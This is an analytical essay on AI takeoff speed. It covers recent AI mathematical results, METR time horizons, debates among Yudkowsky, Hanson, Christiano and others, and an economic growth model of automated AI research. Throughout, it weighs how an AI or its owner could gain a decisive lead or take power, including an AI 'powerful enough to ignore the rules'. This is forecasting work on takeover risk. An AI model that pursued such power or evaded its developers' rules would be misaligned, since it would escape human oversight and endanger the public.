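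On 26 October OpenAI announced progress on another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of what the prize requires. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished and that the committee did not claim to understand it fully.

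The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians as able as Balaban would have solved it by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI did something like a hundred person-years of work, which ten such people could have done in about a decade. People took longer because so few of them were working on it. We can infer little from such a delay about a contest for power, because a government that badly wanted the result could have hired more mathematicians.

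The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, is a much better candidate for a pass. It states that certain points where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero all lie on one line, and generations of mathematicians have tried to prove it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle it but had improved a related result. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof that he and Claude had found, written as 17 million lines of Lean code.

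The next day, specialists certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. This is about as strong as verification gets for a proof too long for anyone to read.

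Neglect cannot explain why the Riemann Hypothesis went unproven for so long. It would be hard to argue that people were about to prove it without AI, so AI probably brought the proof forward by several years, and decades would not be surprising. Claude had human help, though. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he has not yet mastered. The two worked on it for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

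When people and AI solve a problem together, it can be impossible to divide the credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) describes an algebra problem whose solvers said they could not draw a sharp line between their own reasoning and the AI's. Epoch AI now has a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone. The division of credit matters a great deal if the worry is an AI that acts for itself, but not if the worry is a company or a state, which can use whatever its staff and its AI achieve together.

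On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster also published a proof that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported soon afterwards that nobody outside the team had checked it.

### A disputed enzyme system

There is less evidence outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen disputes how much of the discovery was Claude's. The group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

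If the group is right, people had already done much of the work, and Claude saved only the time they still needed to finish, which might be months or nothing. Anyone who relied only on published papers to estimate when people would finish would have guessed too late a date, because the group had not published its findings. The same mistake is possible in any field where researchers keep their results private until they publish, and military research is an extreme case.

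### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take much less time.

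In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

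The horizon would have to double seven times to reach a working year, which is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the 16-hour ceiling. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimates that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. If the 50% horizon grew at the same rate from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach a working year in the second half of 2028. This extrapolates to tasks more than a hundred times longer than any that METR can currently measure well.

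Success on 16-hour tasks is not reliable evidence that a model could complete a year-long project. Suppose that a one-year project consists of 125 stages of 16 hours and fails if any stage does. A model that succeeds at 99% of stages would finish only about 28% of projects, and one that succeeds at half of them would almost never finish. A model could do much better by checking its work and repeating failed stages, but in many fields nobody can tell that a stage has failed until much later.

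Long research may also differ in kind from short tasks. One commenter on Ngo's post had spent a month or two working out the design principles of a new type of lidar, a laser device for measuring distance. By the end he had developed concepts that existed nowhere else, which let him answer new questions about the device almost immediately. He expected AI to manage a one-month task such as summarising a 10,000-page book long before it could develop such concepts. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable of all one-month tasks at the same time, but he expected smaller gaps between them than the commenter did.

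An AI with a fairly short horizon can still pass the research-years test, because the test requires only one success, while METR's measure requires success half the time. Astra's 2 out of 68 would fall far below METR's threshold. Companies can also run many copies. If all 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group had worked for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would have been 880,000 hours, or about a century.

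### From mathematics to other fields

Mathematics may be the easiest field in which to pass such a test. It needs no laboratory, and an AI can check its own proofs repeatedly. Epoch AI raised the possibility that the formal nature of mathematics would make it unusually easy for AI, as happened with chess and Go. In *About FrontierMath* (2026), written in July, Epoch AI added that even the most impressive AI results up to then had applied known techniques without developing new theory. Solving problems is also only part of research. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, finding the right question is often harder, and their benchmark supplies the questions.

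A pass in mathematics is therefore strongest as evidence about fields where checking is also quick and cheap. Some of these fields matter for gaining power. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 using Claude to find weaknesses in cryptography. Genewein and colleagues list a case in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that could let a machine's user gain extra control over it. Most of the world's servers run Linux. An attacker can find out within minutes whether a flaw is real. AI research falls in between, since some improvements show up in a short experiment and others only in a large training run.

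An AI would take longer to get ahead in biology, materials and weapons, because its designs have to be built and tested. It might design a new engine in a day, but people would still have to build the engine, test it and fix its faults before it worked. If people would have taken ten years to develop the same engine without the AI, and eight of those years would go on testing either way, the AI's design may save only two years. An AI could therefore be decades ahead in mathematics but only months ahead in the technologies needed to win a war.

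### What would count as a convincing pass

A fair trial would start with a list of results that researchers want, drawn up before the AI tried any of them. The results should come from several fields where well-funded researchers are already working hard, including some that need a laboratory. Independent experts would consult the groups closest to each result in confidence, then estimate a range of dates for when humans would achieve it without the AI. The company would report every attempt, including its cost and any human help, and outsiders would check the successes.

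Some of the AI's successes would prove nothing, because people would have reached the same results just as soon. Suppose the list has 100 results, and people have an even chance of reaching each one within five years. If the chance is the same every year, people would reach about 13 in the first year. An AI that reached 15 in that year would have shown little, but one that reached 60, spread across all the fields, would have passed the test by a wide margin even if the experts' dates were somewhat wrong.

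Evaluators don't have to guess how long people would need to reach a result if people have already reached it in secret. First Proof, a project Adamczewski and Bloom describe, gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but never published. Expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The proofs were short, but a company or a government could run the same kind of trial with unpublished results that had taken a team of its own scientists five years.

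## Arguments for and against a leap past human level

The research-years test measures an AI's lead at a single moment, but in a ten-year contest it also matters how long the lead stays small. If AI went from slightly better than the best people to strongly superhuman within weeks, the weakly superhuman stage would hardly matter. A stage that lasted for years would give rivals time to build similar systems, and anyone seeking power would have to win it with abilities that a large enough team of experts could match.

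A "leap" can mean either a jump off the trend or very fast progress along it. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, deals with jumps. It measures their size by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain, which is close to applying the research-years test to a trend line. Large jumps are extremely rare in technology, and AI Impacts has seen no argument it finds convincing for expecting one from AGI, though it considers the question open. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates such jumps from progress that is "continuous, but fast", where a single accelerating curve passes human level without a break. The distinction might not matter to people who had only a few months to react.

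### Good's argument and the returns on thinking

In 1965 I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument also depends on an unstated step, that the process can be repeated, with each machine building a better one.

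Good's machine starts far above any individual human, so his argument does not directly apply to a weakly superhuman AI. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks Good set the starting point much higher than necessary. But with a lower starting point, the argument needs another premise, because a slightly better designer might produce only a very slightly better design. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

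Yudkowsky illustrates the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and levels off or dies away if it is below 1. At k = 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

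For AI, the equivalent of k is the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. If it is below 1, Yudkowsky calls the result a "fizzle". On many problems in computer science, performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort, so a thousand times more computing might take a system from 3 units of performance to 6. An AI that put such gains back into improving itself would soon gain almost nothing more. If the figure is slightly above 1, AI improves at a steady exponential rate, as the world economy has. An intelligence explosion requires a figure well above 1 and little delay between improvements.

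François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the ARC reasoning puzzles, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a better brain would not achieve much by itself, because what a mind can do depends heavily on its body, its surroundings and the culture it learns from. He also argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better tools, yet it has advanced at a roughly steady pace despite an enormous increase in the number of scientists.

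Yudkowsky had already answered the comparison with science. He argued that farming, science and computers made people far more productive, but people could not use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could obtain more processors and rewrite its own algorithms. This is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than science has, but it does not answer Chollet's point about surroundings, because an AI that thinks better may still have to wait for the results of experiments.

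In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad focuses on how long the growth would have to last, since an AI that improves itself a few times and then stalls has not caused an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, the computer industry now needs many times more researchers than in the 1970s to keep doubling the number of components on a chip. He also argues that the slowest step in a process tends to hold up the rest.

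Automation would also supply many more researchers. Whether their numbers would grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research depends on the returns to research effort, which economists have tried to estimate. Thorstad's objection is strongest against the claim that a machine could leave humanity unimaginably far behind. But a weakly superhuman AI might need only a few rounds of improvement to become strongly superhuman, so it could gain a decisive advantage even if its progress stalled soon after.

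### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns on thinking are large comes from human ancestry. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder to find than the last, evolution should have slowed down as brains got better, but he sees no sign that it did. By his dates, *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million years to evolve into modern humans. He accepts that these species are arbitrary markers, but brain size also seems to have grown steadily, or even slightly faster with time, over that period. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, which is evidence against theories in which every modest gain in thinking needs exponentially more hardware.

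Yudkowsky also argues from genetics that human intelligence would have stopped improving if later changes to the brain had each brought only a tiny benefit, because most of those changes would have been lost. A mutation that makes its carriers 3% fitter has about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, which would take about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. Mutations with much smaller benefits usually disappear. Evolution improved intelligence by blind trial and error, and Yudkowsky expects engineers to have an easier time because they can plan ahead and use designs that evolution almost never finds, such as the freely rotating wheel.

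The weak point is that fitness is not the same as intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that slightly cleverer individuals might have had many more children, for instance if everyone wanted the cleverest mate. Small gains in intelligence could then have spread even as they became smaller. He also discusses the possibility that people owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. AI systems trained on human writing already have access to that knowledge, so if accumulating it explains most of our lead, there may be no similar gain just above human level.

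Paul Christiano gives a different reply, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so it could easily have missed a design that was much better at it. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned an ape into an animal that could make stone axes and, with the same kind of brain, nuclear reactors, and he thinks AI developers could stumble on a similar change. Christiano can accept that such changes exist, but he has to deny that thousands of well-funded researchers would overlook one until late in AI development.

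A similar argument concerns differences between people. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) imagines an AI that gains two points a year on a made-up scale of intelligence. If an average person scores 100 and Einstein 200, the AI needs 50 years to get from one to the other. Alexander thinks this scale exaggerates the gap, because Einstein's brain came from ordinary variation among people, whereas about five million years of evolution separate humans from chimpanzees. On a scale that reflects this, an average person might score 98 and Einstein 100. The AI would then cover the gap in one year, and after five more it would be as far above Einstein as he was above the "village idiot", who scores 90.

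Christiano thinks his reply about evolution also applies to differences between people, though he admits it is a little weaker there, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for skill with technology than to selecting chimpanzees for it. He once compared the gap between an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann to making a car 50% faster. At the rate the land speed record has risen, that takes about eight years, or less than one year if computing improves ten times as fast as cars. He admitted that this result seemed to undermine his case, and he did not put much trust in the analogy.

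Alexander's conclusion depends on AI moving along his second scale at a constant rate. The scale reflects how hard each step was for evolution, but AI has not followed evolution's path. Language models could write competent essays before robots could get around as well as a rat. When a system is far above the average person at some tasks and below a rat at others, we can't use a scale like this to predict how soon it will pass Einstein.

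### What happened in Go

Alexander's other main example is the board game Go. In 1997 the best program won a prize of 250,000 Taiwanese dollars for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. The following March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Programs took about 18 years to go from losing to children to beating a champion, and the last step, from first beating a professional to beating Lee, took only six months.

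Chess programs improved more slowly, reaching the level of strong amateurs in the late 1970s but not beating the top players every time until about 2006. Anyone who predicts a leap from the example of Go must assume that general ability will behave more like Go than like chess. Few well-funded teams had worked on Go before DeepMind developed AlphaGo, so there was more room for a sudden gain. Christiano expects companies to see AGI coming and to invest heavily well before they reach it, which would leave less room for surprise.

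Alexander also thought that hardware could produce a jump. AlphaGo ran on about 0.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), while the fastest supercomputer of 2016 had nearly 100. If a human-level AI first ran on a machine like AlphaGo's and somebody then moved it to the supercomputer, it could think 200 times faster, even if it became no cleverer. At that speed, an Einstein who made a great discovery every five years would make one about every nine days.

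This assumes that the first human-level AI would run on a small fraction of the hardware its developer could get. That was plausible in 2016, when AI projects were fairly cheap, but it is much less plausible now that the leading companies build enormous data centres for their largest models. They could still use the computing power used for training to run a great many copies of the AI, but they are unlikely to find spare hardware 200 times more powerful.

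### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to change the world the way industry did. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as one invention leading to the next over decades, from gears to the steam engine to the railway. He and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

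Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were considering investing in UberTool, a company whose tools are good for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson thought a real team had once come close to trying this. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his group gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By Hanson's account, Engelbart understood before almost anyone else what such tools would look like. But the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

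Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, a company with a slightly superhuman system could improve it only a little on its own and would depend on the rest of the economy for most of its progress.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's case lacked "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better AI does the programming itself, whereas a better mouse only makes a programmer a little faster. Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how far quality depends on a few crucial choices. Hanson included such dependence in his own list of factors that can put the best competitor far ahead. If the step from good AI to very good AI depended on one such choice, the company that got it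 right could gain a large lead.

Hanson expects more gradual change than Yudkowsky does, but still expects it to be fast. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson has predicted that once AI does much of the work, the world economy will eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year. Even at the slower rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Hanson bases this prediction on earlier changes in the growth rate. Yudkowsky doubts that history can support such a precise forecast, since people who choose different historical comparisons get different answers.

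### A slightly worse AI

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues for a gradual takeoff without relying on Hanson's claim about small insights. He says that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. That AI would have transformed the economy and the world's armies by the time the better one arrived, so the owner of the better AI would face opponents with strong AI of their own.

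Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster world economic growth than any in modern history.

A comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, uses a simple case to estimate how fast AI output would have to grow for a takeoff to count as fast. Suppose that AI can do everything people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much, because the total rises from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced 1/81 as much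 as people, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. This is just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth would make up the difference. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, total output doubles in one year without first doubling over four years, and the takeoff counts as fast.

He said in the comment that he thought AI output was already growing faster than that. He had put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%, and he raised it to 40–50% in the comment. Almost all of the increase was for cases close to the boundary, and he still put the chance of a sudden leap out of nowhere below 10%.

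Fast takeoffs in this sense are rare in the historical record. Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found a probable case near the beginning of agriculture, about 9000 BC, though the records are sparse. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years before, but that case is doubtful because output had already doubled once by 1200.

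Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but he denies that it would be almost as useful. Fermi's reactor was only slightly worse an hour before it began to sustain itself, yet it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were not just slightly slower than their successful one. Yudkowsky also thinks that regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. Cutting the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour achieves little if approval still takes months. He therefore expects the economy to look fairly normal until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the rules.

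Christiano's premise is more convincing for the self-improvement route than for the final attempt to seize power. A slightly worse research tool is probably almost as useful, because its users can correct its mistakes, but a small difference in ability could decide whether an attempt to take over the world succeeds or achieves nothing.

### What the arguments imply just above human level

If each argument were correct, the first weakly superhuman AI would arrive in a different world:

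| Argument | How long AI would stay weakly superhuman | The world when it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with the proportionality thesis | Not long, if each generation takes little time to build | Could be otherwise ordinary |
| Yudkowsky | Probably months or less, though years are possible | Mostly ordinary |
| Alexander | A few years, or days if progress feeds on itself | Mostly ordinary |
| Hanson | Hard to say, since no single AI would stand out | Full of AI from many companies, and growing very fast |
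| Christiano | A few years at most | Already transformed by weaker AI |
| Chollet and Thorstad | Possibly for decades | Changed by AI, but at a pace people can follow |

The record since 2023 supports the gradual view. METR's 50% time horizon rose about sixtyfold in the roughly two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If one model had made that whole gain at once, AI Impacts would have counted it as a jump of about two and a half years. Instead, many models in between each made part of the gain. Several companies have stayed close to the frontier, and AI systems were helping to write their successors' code long before any could replace a researcher. No small team has so far surprised the world with the first capable AI.

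AI has also passed people one field at a time. In 2013 Yudkowsky described a typical intelligence explosion in which an AI improves itself until it can predict how proteins fold, then uses proteins to build molecular machinery. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein folding well enough to start replacing laboratory methods, but it could do little else and had no plans. Today's systems can help prove the Riemann Hypothesis yet fail debugging tasks that an experienced researcher can finish. So far, success at a very hard problem has been a poor sign that an AI could do everything else needed to take power.

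Progress within a single field can still be as fast as it was in Go. AI helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis about four months after Epoch AI had judged that even the best mathematics by AI just applied known techniques. A computer can easily check results in mathematics, as it can in Go, so similar speed is most likely in other fields with easily checked results, including parts of AI research and computer security.

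The economy looks more as Yudkowsky expected. World output is still growing by a few per cent a year, far below the 19% needed to double in four years. If a weakly superhuman AI arrived soon, weaker AI would not yet have transformed governments and armies. Christiano could be right that each system is only a little better than the last but wrong about how well prepared the world would be, because companies can improve AI faster than everyone else can adopt it.

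Past progress doesn't show what happens above human level, because no system has yet been weakly superhuman across the board. Before Fermi's reactor began to sustain itself, its output rose and levelled off each time his team drew the control rod a little further out. Someone judging only by those readings would not have predicted that output would keep rising once the reaction sustained itself. Steady progress in AI so far is similarly compatible with a much faster rise once AI can do all of the research. Yudkowsky, however, expected few systems to fall between those that need outside help to improve and those that improve explosively. Systems that do much of the work on their successors without setting off explosive improvement are weak evidence that this middle range is wider than he thought.

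Steady progress is also compatible with Thorstad's view. Improvements may be getting harder to find, with progress holding steady only because companies have spent rapidly growing sums on chips and researchers. If so, progress would slow when the spending stopped growing, unless AI systems took over enough of the research.

Even if Christiano is right, a great deal could change in ten years. A four-year doubling of the world economy followed by a one-year doubling would take only five years. An AI that began the decade slightly ahead of people could be far ahead by the end without a sudden jump, though other developers' systems would probably have improved too.

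## How AI research could feed on itself

How long an AI stayed only mildly superhuman would depend largely on how much it could contribute to AI research. Suppose a company has an AI that can do every part of its research as well as its staff can. The AI finds a way to run the company's models with half the computing power. The company's chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number at twice the speed. With this extra research capacity, the AI finds the next improvement, which increases capacity again.

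The loop may not speed up, because good ideas also become harder to find, as Thorstad argued. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, but the next doubling takes three times as much work, that doubling will take longer. Economists have an equation for weighing the extra labour against the extra difficulty.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how technology advances, and Ord sets out how later writers adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of a company's AI software, meaning how much AI work it gets from each unit of computing. Let L be the amount of research labour. Efficiency then rises at the rate

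dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where δ stands for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them try the same ideas or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same researchers' monthly percentage improvement in efficiency is about 24% smaller once efficiency has doubled.

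With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model always slows down. Jones explained the steady advance of technology by pointing out that the population, and with it the number of researchers, had kept growing. AI software is different because better software supplies more researchers directly. If AI does all the research, and C is the amount of computing the company devotes to it, then L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

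dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If the company's stock of chips stays the same, only A changes, so growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. If the two exponents are equal, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals.

Researchers usually express this condition with the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. The ratio is convenient because researchers can estimate it from history. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. An r of 1.5 means two doublings of effort produce three doublings of efficiency.

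Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses the letter for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so they are easy to confuse, but they usually have different values. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

### A worked example

If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4 months under those two values, the company ends it with twice as many AI researchers, who do about 1.52 times as much research. Ideas have also become harder to find, so the same amount of research yields a percentage gain about 24% smaller. Efficiency therefore grows about 15% faster than before, and the second doubling takes roughly three and a half months, about 13% less than the first. Each later doubling is shorter than the one before by the same proportion.

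| Pace of progress | Months since the start | Rise in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 0 | None |
| 2 times as fast | 15 | 32-fold |
| 10 times as fast | 28 | 100,000-fold |
| 100 times as fast | 30.6 | 10 billion-fold |

The doubling times add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to 2, so the formula reaches infinity at about 31 months. Progress looks fairly ordinary for most of that time. The pace takes more than a year to double, and nearly all the gain comes in the last few months.

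If we swap the two values, so that λ is 0.4, β is 0.6 and r is 0.67, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the last. After ten years, efficiency is doubling only once every 22 months, less than a fifth of the starting pace. But the same chips can by then do about 5,000 times as much AI work as at the start. There is no intelligence explosion if r is below 1, but over a decade the owner of a weakly superhuman AI could still gain a great deal from software alone.

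### What the data say about r

The main estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. All three values are above the threshold, but their 90% intervals are wide. They run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third rules out a slowdown.

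Chan and colleagues used these results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements now take to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. On these figures, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

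This is much faster than the worked example, even though r is slightly lower, at 1.39, because r determines only whether progress accelerates. How sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which is 0.39 for Chan and colleagues and 0.2 in the example. Efficiency therefore has to rise only about 370-fold in their calculation before the pace is ten times as fast, compared with 100,000-fold in the example.

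| Case | λ | β | r | First doubling | Later doublings | Tenfold pace | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4 months | Each 13% shorter | 28 months | 31 months |
| Example reversed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 4 months | Each 15% longer | Never | Never |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | Each 24% shorter | 17 months | 19 months |
| The same r with λ held to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | Each 18% shorter | 23 months | 26 months |

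A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast, but λ was meant to account for duplicated effort, and Ord gives its maximum as 1. Companies were also buying far more computing in those years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the computing. If λ is held to 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold pace takes about 23 months, as the last row of the table shows. The six-month difference would matter to a rival trying to catch up, but it is small compared with ten years.

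Chan and colleagues accept that growth in computing may have pushed the estimates of r too high. Some software improvements only help very large models, so a company with a fixed stock of chips might never have benefited from them. The measure of research labour is also rough. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas proved useful. If the number of people left out grew faster or more slowly than the number counted, the estimate of r is wrong.

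There are also reasons to think r could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as further training or better tools for the model to use. They also generally measure the compute needed to train a model, whereas L = CA most naturally describes the compute needed to run one, and nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

The length of the first doubling is uncertain too, and every date in the table changes in proportion to it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. Efficiency would double every 7.6 months at threefold a year, the rate the paper uses in its own calculation, and every 3.6 months at tenfold a year. With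 Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, progress would reach ten times its starting pace after 29 months in the first case and 14 months in the second.

If nothing outside the equation, such as a shortage of computing or data, holds research back, these estimates make acceleration after full automation more likely than not, but far from certain. A modest error in r could change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown, and Ord notes that near such a borderline, measurements this rough are of very little use for predicting what will happen.

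### Estimates of size and speed

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

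In the worked example, efficiency doubles about 11 times in the twelve months before progress reaches ten times its starting pace. That is nearly four years of software progress at the starting rate. Davidson and Houlden set a more demanding standard. A year of recent AI progress includes gains from more chips as well as better software, and in their scenario software alone has to supply all of it.

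Their model also differs from the example in how it begins and ends. It allows for a jump in the pace of research when the company first puts its automated researchers to work. The example has no such jump, and neither does Chan and colleagues' calculation, which starts at the pace mostly human researchers have achieved. Yet Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. If λ is 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research 63 times as fast on the first day. That figure is almost certainly too high, because the equation leaves out the computing the researchers would need for experiments, but some jump is plausible.

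Davidson and Houlden's model limits how efficient software can become, because r cannot stay above 1 for ever. Chan and colleagues point out that AI will eventually reach computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away they are. If software could improve only 1,000-fold, the pace would still reach ten times its starting level with Chan and colleagues' figures, but only about four times in the worked example. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

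The estimate of this limit is mostly guesswork. One author explained in a comment on the work that he had interviewed people about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the answers. He agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulations allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. If the range also extended downwards, it could make small ones more likely too. The 60% and 20% are best read as informed guesses about how the inputs combine.

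### While people still do part of the work

The equation L = CA does not count human researchers, so it only applies once AI does all the research. Until then, doubling AI's efficiency does not double the research workforce, which makes the loop weaker.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out what it would take for AI progress to speed up by itself at this earlier stage, without any growth in computing or human staff. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. On their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also assumed that efficiency and total research effort (computing as well as people) had both been tripling each year, so a doubling of effort had produced about one doubling of efficiency. For progress to accelerate by itself, an extra 4.5 points would therefore have to more than double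 research effort, which means raising it by more than about 15% per point.

To see how close AI companies are to progress that accelerates by itself, Cunningham and colleagues used an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, this is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, so the real gain may be smaller. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though they expect the gain per point to be increasing.

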